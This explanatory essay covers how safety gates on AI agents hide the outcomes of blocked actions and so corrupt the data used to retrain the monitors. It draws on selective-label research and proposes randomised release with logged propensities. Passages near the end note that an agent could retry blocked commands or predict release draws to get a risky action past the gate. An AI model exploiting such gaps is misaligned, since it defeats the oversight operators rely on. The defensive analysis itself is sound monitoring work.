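# Training monitors for catastrophic AI actions when the safety gate hides the outcomes

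## How a safety gate removes the monitor's own training data

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a working definition of an AI agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions such as running code, calling outside services or sending messages to other agents. This covers both a program that fixes one line of code and one that moves money. Some of these actions do damage that nobody can undo, so operators often have each action checked before it is carried out. A second model, the monitor, scores each proposed action for the risk of serious harm. A rule, the gate, uses the score to allow the action, block it or stop the run.

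The monitor needs examples to learn from, and its operator needs more examples to test it. Real actions with known consequences would be best, but a blocked action has no consequences. If the gate stops an agent from running a command that seems to delete a customer database, nobody finds out whether the command would have deleted it or was pointed at a test copy and would have done nothing. The better the gate works, the fewer real disasters its records contain. Engineers can recover some of the lost information by releasing a few blocked actions at random, having people or models judge blocked actions, re-running them in a saved copy of the environment, or borrowing incidents from other operators. All of these methods have drawbacks and rest on assumptions, and judging those assumptions requires knowing exactly what the gate hides.

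### The monitor and the gate

*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2026) describes the arrangement for a coding agent. The agent proposes a tool call, the monitor scores it, and the gate runs the call, ends the episode, or refuses the call and lets the agent try again. In the paper's toy episode, four successive calls score 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. A gate with a threshold of 0.94 ends the episode at the third call, so the fourth never happens. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a similar gate in its auto mode.

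The monitor must score an action before it is executed, so its only inputs are the history of the run and the proposed action. AgentDoG-Step, a guardrail model from *AgentDoG2* (2026), takes those inputs and a description of the available tools, but not the result of the action, and returns a short rationale with a verdict of safe or unsafe. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives a formal definition with the same order of events, in which the gate decides before the irreversible action commits and a blocked action has no effect.

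A blocked action still leaves a record of the attempt. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) says a rejected request belongs in the audit trail but not in the sequence of completed effects. For every blocked action, then, a good log shows what the agent tried to do and how the monitor scored it, but not what would have happened if the action had gone ahead.

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than one billion dollars in damage. According to an analysis of the bill for the California Assembly, the property damage must come from a single incident. The operator of a coding agent will usually set a far lower threshold. Zhao and colleagues mention a provider that separated its development and production databases only after a coding agent had deleted production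 data.

Catastrophic actions are rare wherever the line is drawn, so there are few examples to train on. They are also severe and hard to reverse, so developers can't get more examples in the usual way, by letting the actions happen and cleaning up afterwards. Even actions that are merely irreversible seem to be rare. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public interface, 0.8% appeared irreversible, and Anthropic's example of one is an email to a customer, which is far less serious than a catastrophe. The figure is only an estimate, because Anthropic's model Claude classified the calls one at a time, with little information about the systems that customers had built around the agent.

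### Two outcomes for every action

Some notation makes the gap precise. Let x stand for everything the monitor sees when the agent proposes an action, s(x) for the monitor's score, and τ for the gate's threshold. Write A = 1 if the gate allows the action and A = 0 if it blocks it. Every action then has two potential outcomes, a term from causal inference for what would follow under each possible decision:

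- Y(1) is 1 if the action would lead to serious harm when allowed, and 0 if it would not.
- Y(0) is 1 if serious harm would follow even though the gate blocked the action, and 0 if it would not.

The log can hold only the outcome of the decision that the gate actually took:

Y = A · Y(1) + (1 − A) · Y(0)

D'Amour (2025) explains the same notation with loans in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, but numbers the two decisions the other way round. A lender who turns an applicant down knows the result at once, since there can be no default without a loan. A gate that ends the run is similar. Zhao and colleagues have the operator specify in advance how to score a stopped run. It counts as a failed task and keeps any harm already done, but adds none. Under that convention, Y(0) is 0. A gate that refuses the call and lets the agent retry is harder to handle, because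 the agent may cause the same harm another way.

| | Y(1): harm if allowed | Y(0): harm if blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Gate allowed the action | Seen | Unseen, but 0 by convention if a block ends the run |
| Gate blocked the action | Unseen: the censored outcome | Seen |

The whole difficulty is in the lower left cell, and it is open to question whether any fact is missing there. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) allows for two readings. The label may exist for every case but be hidden for rejected ones, or it may come into existence only when a case is accepted and be undefined otherwise. A command to wipe a disk fits the first reading well, because the disk's contents determine what would have happened. A message to a supplier fits it less well, because the harm would depend on what the supplier, and then the agent, did next. For actions like this, a probability of harm makes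 more sense than a hidden yes-or-no label.

As D'Amour explains, the notation also assumes that the outcome for one case depends only on the decision in that case, not on how anyone reached that decision or on decisions in other cases. Loan applications come close to meeting this assumption, but steps in one agent's run do not, because a block at step three changes what the agent proposes at step four. Ray similarly notes that once blocking alters later proposals, scores collected without a gate may not measure how well the monitor and gate would perform together.

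### A running example

In a hypothetical case, an agent proposes 1,000,000 actions, each a separate event with a definite but hidden outcome. The gate blocks 1,000 of them, including 100 that would have done serious harm. Another 10 harmful actions score below the threshold, so the gate allows them.

| | Harmful if allowed | Harmless if allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 100 (unseen) | 900 (unseen) | 1,000 (seen) |
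| Allowed | 10 (seen) | 998,990 (seen) | 999,000 (seen) |
| Total | 110 (unseen) | 999,890 (unseen) | 1,000,000 (seen) |

Recall is the share of harmful actions that the gate blocks, here 100/110, or about 91%. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that it lets through, 10/110, or about 9%. Precision is the share of blocked actions that were harmful, 100/1,000, or 10%. With harm this rare, 10% precision may be worthwhile, since the operator gives up nine harmless actions for each harmful one the gate prevents. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the gate blocks, 900/999,890, or about 0.09%.

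The operator can't compute any of these, because each requires knowing that the 1,000 blocked actions split into 100 and 900, and the log has only the total. The operator sees 1,000 blocks and 10 harms, and even the count of 10 assumes that someone notices every harm that gets through. The operator would see the same two numbers if all 1,000 blocked actions had been harmless and the gate had prevented nothing.

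Using only cases with known outcomes makes the recall estimate worse. The log contains 10 known harms, and they are known only because the gate let them through. An operator who measured recall on these cases alone would get 0 out of 10, even though the gate actually catches 91% of harmful actions.

An operator can use the log to evaluate a stricter threshold but not a looser one, because outcomes are missing only for the actions the gate blocked. D'Amour saw the same pattern as a graduate student, while consulting for a company that wanted to use machine learning in microlending. When the model rejected applicants whom the human loan officers had approved, repayment records showed whether it was right. When the model would have approved applicants whom the officers had refused, there was no loan and so no record. In the example, the gate blocked 1,000 actions. If a stricter threshold would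 have blocked 2,000, the additional 1,000 all ran, and the log shows how many of the 10 harms were among them. If a looser threshold would have blocked only 500, the other 500 have no outcomes. Zhao and colleagues therefore advise deployers to log under the most permissive gate that is still safe.

### Where the problem got its name

Data like these have selective labels, meaning that the true label is recorded only for cases that an earlier decision let through. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term, with bail as its main example. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return for a hearing only if the judge releases the defendant. Researchers testing whether an algorithm would predict better than judges therefore have outcomes only for released defendants, who are not a random sample of all defendants.

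Such comparisons matter because over 60% of the US population lives in jurisdictions that use risk assessment tools in pretrial decisions, according to Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, point to the same problem in lending and in diagnosis, where a hospital has clinical measurements for every patient but a final diagnosis only for those it tested. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the problem to 1983 medical work by Begg and Greenes on verification bias, the error in estimates of a test's accuracy when only selected patients go on to the definitive examination.

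The 2017 paper used two observable quantities. The acceptance rate is the share of cases let through, and the failure rate is the share of all cases that were let through and then went badly. In the running example these are 99.9% and 10 in a million. To compare algorithms with judges, the paper also proposed a method called contraction, which relies on differences in leniency between judges. Lenient judges release people whom strict judges would detain, so the outcomes for those people can be observed.

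That solution depends on disagreement among judges. A single monitor with a single threshold provides no such disagreement, which is the main reason a safety gate is a harder case than the bail courts.

### Why a fixed threshold is the worst case

The propensity of an action is the probability, at the moment of decision, that the gate would allow it:

p(x) = P(A = 1 | x)

Overlap, also called positivity, means that p(x) is above zero for every kind of action that occurs. When it holds, some actions of each kind get through, so with enough data the operator can learn how each kind turns out. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives single values, rather than ranges, for the quantities it studies under two conditions. The first is strict overlap, meaning that p(x) never falls below some fixed positive number. The second is that labels are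 missing at random given the record, meaning that among cases with the same x, whether one got through gives no further information about whether it was harmful.

Human decisions often break the second condition because judges and loan officers act on impressions that aren't in the file. An automated gate can meet it if the log keeps the monitor's inputs and score, since these are everything that went into the decision. This no longer holds where a person can overrule the gate for unrecorded reasons, and Anthropic estimated that 73% of the tool calls in its sample came from agents that appeared to have a human in the loop in some way.

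Overlap is where the automated gate fails, and it fails completely. With a fixed threshold,

p(x) = 1 if s(x) < τ, and p(x) = 0 if s(x) ≥ τ

Every kind of action has a propensity of either one or zero. The operator sees the outcome of every action below the threshold and of none above it, however long the system runs. If the monitor is any good, most of the harmful actions are above the threshold. In the running example, that region contains 0.1% of all proposed actions and 91% of the harmful ones.

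De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argued that overlap is rarely a reasonable assumption under selective labels, even when the file contains everything relevant, because the cases that decision-makers find easiest to reject never enter the labelled data. In New Hampshire, for example, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so a model trained on released defendants has almost no data about such people. It will still produce a number for them, but that number is extrapolated from other defendants and may be wrong. The model learns P(Y(1) = 1 | x, A = 1), the chance of harm among cases let through, while the user wants P(Y(1) = 1 | x), the chance of harm among all cases. If the gate always blocks a kind of action, the first probability is undefined for that kind.

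Adding randomness to the gate helps only if it gives blocked actions some chance of running. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?*, study a gate with a different purpose, in which a predictor that uses little compute picks which computations to run on a model that uses much more. Their rule selects at random among the candidates that clear a cutoff, and a setting controls how random the selection is. Candidates that miss the cutoff have zero probability of being selected at every finite value of that setting. A case that the predictor wrongly rejects may therefore never run, and its score may never be corrected. They call the labels "missing not at random" because the predictor's own estimate determines which outcomes appear. If the log keeps that estimate, the more exact diagnosis is lack of overlap, meaning that some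 cases have no chance of running, which the gate's designer can address.

Their gate saves money and a safety gate prevents harm, so the two hide different mistakes. Their predictor never learns that it discarded something useful, while a safety monitor never learns that a kind of action it always blocks was harmless. Harmful actions that the monitor allows are discovered, but only after the harm has happened.

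### Rare, late and wrong labels

Selective labels are easy to confuse with more familiar defects in training data, such as class imbalance, but the usual remedies for those defects do not fix them. Class imbalance means that one kind of case is far rarer than the other. In the running example, only 110 in a million actions are harmful. If every outcome were recorded, collecting more data would overcome the shortage of harmful examples, since ten million actions would provide about 1,100. With the gate in place, ten million actions provide about 100 harms that the operator can see and 10,000 blocked actions that it cannot label as harmful or harmless. Giving extra weight to the harmful examples does not help either, because the only ones available are those the monitor scored too low to block.

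Unlike a delayed label, a label missing because of selective labeling never arrives. De-Arteaga and colleagues worked with a data set that has both problems, the records of a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. If a call worker screened a call in for investigation, the label was whether the child was placed outside the home within the next 730 days, so an analyst has to wait two years for it. Calls that the worker screened out have no label, even after two years.

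Repeated or more careful measurement can reduce the errors in noisy labels, but a blocked action has no outcome to measure, so its label is missing. Careless bookkeeping can turn missing labels into wrong ones. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* writes the recorded label as the true label multiplied by a selection indicator, which is 1 for cases let through and 0 for the rest. Read literally, that product gives every blocked action a 0, the same label as an action that ran and did no harm. Training on these labels would teach the monitor that 100 harmful actions were safe. Labeling every blocked action as harmful would instead mislabel the 900 harmless ones.

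## What goes wrong when a monitor is retrained on the gated record

New models, tools and customers bring kinds of action that a monitor has never scored, so its operator has to retrain it from time to time. The obvious training set is the gate's own log. Before using it, the operator must decide what to do with the blocked actions, which have no outcomes. The easy options are to drop them, to label them all harmless, or to label them all harmful. Applied to the running example of a million actions, these rules give very different training sets:

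| Rule for blocked actions | Examples | Labelled harmful | Wrong labels | Old gate's apparent recall | Old gate's apparent precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 999,000 | 10 | 0 | 0% | Undefined |
| Call harmless | 1,000,000 | 10 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| Call harmful | 1,000,000 | 1,010 | 900 | 99% | 100% |
| True labels | 1,000,000 | 110 | 0 | 91% | 10% |

The last two columns show the results the operator would get by testing the old gate against the same labels. These results look best under the rule that adds the most wrong labels.

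### Dropping the blocked actions

Dropping the blocked actions adds no wrong labels, but the only harmful examples left are the 10 that the old monitor missed. Suppose the old monitor caught commands that delete databases and missed slow leaks of customer data. The training set then contains 10 leaks and no harmful deletions. A new monitor might still give deletions a high score, but nothing in the data trains it to. If it catches every leak but no harmful deletions, recall falls from 91% to 9%, and 100 harmful deletions go ahead in the next million actions.

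Unlike those deletions, a harmless kind of action that the gate always blocks never appears in later training sets. Valdrighi and colleagues prove in Proposition 3.1 that the resulting error can be as large as the model's parameters allow.

In the example, 90% of cases have x = −1 and the other 10% have x = 1. Every case would turn out well if allowed. The model has a single parameter θ, which ranges from 0 to some limit B. It estimates the probability of a good outcome as σ(θx), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the gate allows a case if θx is at least 0.

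If the operator could see every outcome, the average loss, a standard penalty for confident wrong predictions, would be

L(θ) = 0.9 log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 log(1 + e^(−θ))

The slope of this function is σ(θ) − 0.1. Since θ is never negative, σ(θ) is at least 0.5, so the loss always rises with θ and the best choice is θ = 0. Now suppose the operator deploys a model with any θ above 0. The gate allows x = 1 and blocks x = −1, and after the operator drops the blocked cases the loss is

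L(θ) = log(1 + e^(−θ))

This loss always falls as θ rises, so retraining sets θ to B. The correct value was 0, so the error equals the full width of the parameter range, even though the population never changed.

With B = 5, the retrained model gives the blocked cases a 0.7% chance of turning out well, when all of them would. Its loss on the allowed cases falls from 0.69 to 0.007, so the training run looks very successful, but its loss on all cases rises from 0.69 to 4.5. Retraining keeps θ at 0 if it starts at exactly 0, because that gate allows everything. But if θ starts at 0.001, the next round moves it to B, and it stays there in every later round.

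The example is deliberately extreme. The model has no constant term, so it can't represent every case as fine, and the best it can do is assign each case a probability of 1/2. Adding a constant b would not solve the problem, because the allowed cases would constrain only θ + b, while the prediction for the blocked cases depends on b − θ. The proposition shows how badly retraining can go wrong, but it is little evidence of how badly it usually does.

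In a less artificial test, Valdrighi and colleagues simulated 400 rounds of lending, each with 100,000 applicants whose credit scores responded to the lender's model. Retraining only on accepted applicants ended further from the solution with full labels than their worst-case method did. A method that reused data from earlier rounds did almost exactly as badly as retraining only on accepted applicants.

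*Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring* (2026) shows the same limits of older data in a system that cannot observe demand above the level it has set. A naive learner combines old, complete observations with new, cut-off ones, giving the new ones a weight ρ. Even if it starts at the true average, its next estimate is too low by ρΔ, where Δ is the shortfall that the cut-off causes. A larger share of old data slows the drift, but the drift stops only if the learner ignores the new data.

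A hospital study offers some evidence in favour of dropping cases. CHARTwatch, a model, has predicted deterioration among patients on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since 2020. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) simulated its retraining and found that removing patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate may help. Patients who had an alert and deteriorated anyway stayed in the data, so the model still had examples of serious risk. A gate that stops every flagged action leaves no such examples, so the same rule would remove every action it blocked.

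Dropping blocked cases also distorts testing. *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* (Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues, 2017) reports simulations in which excluding treated patients gave correct estimates of a model's performance only when treatment was random. When doctors mostly treated high-risk patients, the remaining patients were too alike for a fair test of whether the model could tell them apart. A gate with a fixed threshold is the extreme case of this selection, because it blocks every action that scores above the threshold.

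### Calling blocked actions harmless

If the operator labels every blocked action harmless, the actions that the old monitor scored as most dangerous have a harm rate of zero in the new training set, lower than the rate among the actions it allowed. The retrained monitor therefore learns to assign lower risk to actions with the features that raised the old monitor's scores.

Suppose the monitor's score for this kind of action is the share of past examples labelled harmful, and the gate blocks anything that scores 1% or more. Blocked actions are labelled harmless, so if the operator trains only on the latest round, the score falls to 0% after a round of blocking. The gate then allows all 1,000 actions in the next round, and 100 of them do serious harm. The score rises to 10%, the gate blocks the next 1,000 actions, and the cycle repeats, with serious harm every second round. If the operator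 trains on all past rounds together, the harm recurs every tenth round, because the false harmless labels take longer to bring the average below 1%.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) analyses this kind of repeated updating in general. Successive scores may alternate between two values, as in the example, or settle at a value that matches the risk remaining after people act on it. The second result is more likely when people vary how much they do with the score. Suppose patients have a 50% risk without treatment, and doctors reduce it by a proportion equal to the score. A score of 50% cuts the observed risk to 25%. The retrained model gives 25%, the doctors do less, and the risk rises to 37.5%. The score eventually settles at 33%, which correctly predicts patients' risk under the resulting care but understates their untreated risk.

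ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation in which a hospital mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. Specificity here is the share of surviving patients that the model correctly leaves unflagged. A new mortality model also lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if a model for acute kidney injury was already in use. An operator with separate monitors for data loss and data leaks could face the same interference, because a block by either monitor hides both outcomes.

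For CHARTwatch, Colacci and colleagues found a much smaller loss. AUC fell by less than 2% per retraining, although the losses added up over time. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random case with the event above a random case without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. One likely reason for the small loss is that alerts seldom changed the outcome. In the simulation closest to the hospital's experience, an alert had a 10% chance of saving the patient. A gate that ends the run changes the outcome of every harmful action it blocks, so the CHARTwatch estimate is probably a poor guide to the gate's effect.

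### Calling blocked actions harmful

Labelling every blocked action harmful at least keeps the known dangers in the training set. But most of the harmful labels are then wrong, so the new monitor mostly learns to predict what the old gate blocked. The errors also accumulate. If the new monitor blocks another kind of harmless action, those actions are labelled harmful in the next training set, and the log will never contain an outcome that contradicts the label.

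Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, studied this process with intensive care records. In their motivating example, a model wrongly classes a patient as terminally ill, doctors switch to palliative care, and the patient dies, so the record appears to confirm the prediction. They trained a model to predict death within 48 hours, then updated it year by year, relabelling every false alarm as a death. The model's real performance got worse, although in such a loop its performance against the recorded labels can seem stable or even improve.

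The alarm threshold made a large difference. A threshold chosen to maximise F1, a common measure that combines precision and recall, gave a false-alarm rate of 19%, and the model deteriorated faster than with a threshold that gave 9%. Even a low false-alarm rate is dangerous when real events are rare. As Adam and colleagues point out, if 99% of cases are negative, a false-alarm rate of 1% corrupts 0.99% of all labels, about as many as there are real events. In the running example, the false-alarm rate is only 0.09%, but the 900 actions falsely labelled harmful outnumber the 110 truly harmful ones by about eight to one.

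Adam and colleagues also found that correcting a random half of the false alarms protected the model better than moving the threshold to halve their number. A stricter threshold removes the borderline errors but leaves the confident ones in the training data, while random correction corrects some of each.

Evidence on self-labelling also comes from robotics. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Keep or Roll Back?*, studied driving systems that improve over repeated rounds, with a learned critic scoring each new version. They compared the critic's reported gains with true scores from a city never used in training. After the first round, a critic updated on its own preferences overstated the gain by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. A critic updated on true labels still overstated it by 0.045, partly because real gains in the training cities did not carry over to the new one. In robot-arm tasks,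 the system's own classifier accepted 65 of 196 failures in one round, but the policies still ended up better whether or not that classifier made the decisions.

### Alarms that look wrong because they worked

The same feedback makes it hard to tell whether a deployed monitor is any good. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a septic shock alarm that predicts low blood pressure within six hours. When it sounds, clinicians give the patient fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment works, the patient's blood pressure stays up, and anyone who later compares predictions with outcomes will count the alarm as false. The models that lead to the most successful treatment may therefore appear the least accurate.

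*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated this with a model whose real accuracy stayed constant. When the probability of treatment rose by 0.16, measured recall was off by about 40% of its true value and measured precision by about 65%. If every block by a gate prevents the harm, and the operator counts the absence of harm as a false alarm, measured recall and precision are both zero.

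This makes real results harder to interpret. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* examined the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model in 227,091 hospital encounters. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, but precision was low and staff faced a heavy burden of alerts. Both false alarms and alerts that lead to successful prevention lower precision, so we can't tell them apart from the precision figure alone.

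A prediction can also bring about the event it predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that withholds ECMO, a treatment in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body, from patients with a predicted survival below 10%. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 gives a 9% chance to a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital withholds ECMO from such patients and they die, so the model's next version gives them a 0% chance. Improvements in ECMO might have saved some of them, but the hospital can't find out. The retrained model makes the same mistake as a monitor that treats every blocked action as harmful, except that withholding ECMO can cause the deaths the model predicts.

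### Harmful deployments with good scores

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when a deployment can do harm without lowering the model's AUC. In their main example, a hospital stops giving palliative radiotherapy to every patient with end-stage cancer and reserves it for those whom a model expects to survive longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients who would have benefited. They now die sooner, the difference between the two groups widens, and the model's AUC goes up.

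The running example shows how this could happen with a gate. We treat the monitor's score as a yes-or-no flag on each of 1,000 actions, and count every harm that follows, whether from an action or from a block. Before the gate exists, all actions run. The operator might then install a gate that prevents all the harm from flagged actions, or one that causes harm itself, for instance by stopping an agent halfway through a database migration.

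| | Harms after flagged actions | Harms after other actions | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 100 | 10 | 0.954 |
| Gate prevents all flagged harm | 0 | 10 | 0.500 |
| Gate's own blocks cause 200 harms | 200 | 10 | 0.976 |

The useful gate reduces the monitor's AUC to chance level, while the damaging gate raises it. Counting a stopped run as adding no harm would hide the damage in the last row, so an operator who does this should check the effects of the blocks separately.

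A fall in AUC can also be a bad sign. If the operator had previously blocked all of these actions, and the new gate began to allow the unflagged ones, a fall would mean that harm had increased among the actions it let through. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, in their simple setting, three facts determine whether a new policy did harm: whether the predicted event is good or bad, whether the earlier policy treated every patient or none, and whether AUC rose or fell. Their result assumes a single yes-or-no feature whose distribution stays the same. It also assumes that the earlier policy treated all patients alike, so it can help with the first gate an operator installs but not directly with a retrained gate that replaces another.

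Calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual rates, can mislead in a similar way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if it changes no treatment decisions, or changes them only where treatment has no effect. If a monitor predicts harm from 10% of flagged actions, and harm still follows 10% of them after the gate starts blocking them, the gate is not preventing harm.

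### Finding out what a changed score means

The most useful missing number is the rate of harm that would occur without the gate. Ansari and colleagues derive formulas that use it to recover a model's true performance. For recall, the formula amounts to

Recall = 1 − (harms among allowed actions) / (harms that would occur without the gate)

With the running example's true total of 110 harms, the formulas give the correct recall and precision. But if only 20 of the million actions would have done harm without the gate, recall would be 50% with the same log.

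An operator could estimate that number from records that predate the gate, if the agent and its work have not changed since. Ansari and colleagues call the equivalent assumption in hospitals untestable and often false. They suggest estimating the effect of treatment separately and using that estimate to work out what would have happened without the model. This can work in medicine because some patients received the treatment before the model was introduced and others did not. With a gate, the effect of a block is the harm it prevented, which is the censored outcome.

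A test set from outside the training loop can show whether the monitor has got worse, regardless of how the gate has affected the log. In driving tests where Huang and colleagues knew the true result, an evaluation that the training process could not influence accepted 11 of 12 real improvements and none of 59 losses. To do the same for a monitor, the operator would need dangerous actions that have known outcomes and resemble what the agent does now.

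Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend measuring the effect of the whole system with randomised trials that give some caregivers access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that these trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. The direct equivalent for a gate would be to switch it off in some deployments, which is unacceptable if the agent could cause a catastrophe. A more limited experiment would keep the gate on everywhere but let through a small random share of the less dangerous actions it would otherwise block, much as the payments company Stripe has done to test its fraud model.

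## Releasing some blocked actions at random and logging the odds

Stripe handles card payments for online businesses. Its fraud system, Radar, scores each payment and can block it. Nobody disputes a payment that never went through, so the company doesn't learn which blocked payments were fraudulent. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk by Manapat about work at Stripe, describes how this affected later models. A model trained on payments from January to September 2013 looked good when the team tested it on October's payments. A year later, the team trained and tested a new model in the same way, with the same features and algorithm, and it was much worse. The old model had spent the year blocking fraud, which kept much of it out of the new model's training data. Manapat did not think changes in fraudsters' methods explained so large a drop.

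### From a flat 5% to a sliding scale

The simplest remedy is to release a random 5% of the payments that would otherwise be blocked, which are those scoring above a threshold of, say, 50 out of 100. In Manapat's made-up example, 100,000 of a million payments score above 50, so the system releases about 5,000 of them. If 4,000 of those prove fraudulent, precision is 80%. Each released payment represents 20 that scored above the threshold, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 are fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments score below 50 and go through as usual, so recall is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%.

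For retraining, the team drops the payments that stayed blocked and gives each released payment a weight of 20 and each payment that was never blocked a weight of 1. In the running example, a 5% release would let through about 50 of the 1,000 blocked actions, and on average 5 of those 50 would be harmful. With a weight of 20, those 5 count as 100 harmful examples, alongside the 10 that the monitor missed.

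Releasing blocked payments at the same rate for every score spends too much on the obvious cases. If the model is any good, a payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent, so releasing it costs money and provides little information, while the model's prediction is uncertain at 51. Manapat therefore recommends a propensity function, which lowers the chance of release as the score rises. Many payments get through at 51, fewer at 60, and perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 at 100. A risk team might deliberately allow $10,000 of fraud a month, and the function determines how that budget is divided among the scores.

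An agent's gate could release far fewer harmful actions this way. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 blocked actions score just over the threshold, with 10 harmful ones among them, and the other 500 score high, with 90 harmful ones. A flat 5% release rate would let through 50 actions on average, 5 of them harmful. Releasing 9% of the first group and 1% of the second would also let through 50 on average, but only 1.8 of them would be harmful. However, each high-scoring release would then count for 100 actions instead of 20, and large weights can make estimates unstable. At Stripe, the measured precision and recall jumped when single payments with a weight of 10,000 entered or left the 90-day window.

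The same log can test thresholds that nobody has tried. Manapat works through four payments with known outcomes:

| Score | Chance of being allowed | Weight | Fraudulent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 1 | No |
| 45 | 100% | 1 | Yes |
| Between 50 and 62 | 25% | 4 | No |
| 65 | 20% | 5 | Yes |

Blocking payments that score above 50 stops 9 units of weight, of which 5 are fraudulent, so precision is 56%. Recall is 83%, because the block catches 5 of the 6 fraudulent units. Raising the threshold to 62 would let the legitimate payment through and raise precision to 100% without changing recall. Four payments are far too few to rely on, but without random release even a huge log would have no outcomes for scores between 50 and 62.

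The method also works only if the events are independent, and payments often aren't. A fraudster whose card is declined may try it ten times in a row. Manapat handles this by treating the whole payment session as one event and allowing or blocking all of it. Agents also retry. If a gate makes a new 5% draw each time, an agent that tries the same blocked command ten times has a 40% chance of getting it through, but the logged probability is 5%. Reusing one draw for every retry avoids this. Releasing the rest of the run as well would be closer to Stripe's session rule, but it would expose the operator to whatever the agent does next.

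### What to record at the moment of decision

Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, describe Microsoft's Decision Service, which chose news stories for the MSN home page and picked at random a third of the time. It recorded the context, the choice and the probability of that choice on the spot, and added the outcome later. A gate that releases actions at random needs a similar record:

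| Field | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Context, stored as values | A link to a database may lead to different data by the time of training |
| Score and threshold | Analysts can't tell a random release from an ordinary approval |
| Monitor version | Analysts may mix scores from different monitors |
| Random draw, or the seed behind it | Engineers can't replay the decision or check the randomisation |
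| Propensity | Nobody knows how many actions a release stands for |
| Final decision, with any human override | The recorded probability may belong to a different decision |
| Outcome window | Slow harms look like harmless actions |

Agarwal and colleagues deliberately corrupted a day of MSN data to measure the effect of bad logging. They compared a policy's estimated performance in training with its performance on held-out data. With correct data, the two figures agreed to within 5%. When they overrode 10% of the choices, as an editor might, but kept the original probabilities, the figures differed by a factor of 3. Removing users' demographic details made them differ by a factor of 2.4. The largest gap, a factor of 8.7, came from including the choice itself among the model's inputs. A gate's operator would make the same mistake by leaving a "released" flag in the monitor's training features.

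The outcome window is how long the operator waits for harm before recording that there was none. MSN waited ten minutes for a click on any article. Without a uniform wait, outcomes that arrive early can bias the training. When Agarwal and colleagues moved the clicks on the two most popular articles ahead of the rest, the training estimate came out 1.3 times too high. Stripe allowed 60 days because cardholders take time to notice fraud. A data leak may take longer to discover.

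The Decision Service seeded its random-number generator with the event's key and an application ID, so engineers could reproduce every draw. A gate should probably add a secret to the seed, because an agent that could predict the draws could save its riskiest action for a draw that would release it.

Some operators will not have logged the propensities. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl et al., 2010) addresses this problem in online advertising by estimating the propensities from how often each ad appeared. It sets a floor, τ, on these estimates so that no outcome can count more than 1/τ times. Even a system that never randomised can provide usable data. If it always showed one ad on Monday and another on Tuesday, the method treats it as having chosen each ad half the time, provided that the two days' visitors were alike.

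The resulting bias can be as large as the error in the estimated propensity divided by the floor, so estimates are especially sensitive to errors at low release rates. If the true rate was 5% and the reconstruction gives 4%, each harm counts for 25 actions instead of 20, an overcount of 25%. At a true rate of 50%, the same one-point error changes the count by 2%. The floor introduces an error in the other direction, because it undercounts the outcomes of actions that rarely ran. This leads an advertiser to undervalue an ad, and it makes the actions a gate blocks most often look less harmful than they are. If the threshold never moved and nothing was released, the true propensity above it was zero, so there is nothing to reconstruct.

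### Apple tasting

Learning theorists call this kind of one-sided feedback "apple tasting". *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) describes a learner who receives apples one at a time and either tastes or discards each. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner never finds out which discarded apples were good. For a gate, tasting means allowing an action, discarding means blocking it, and a rotten apple is a harmful action.

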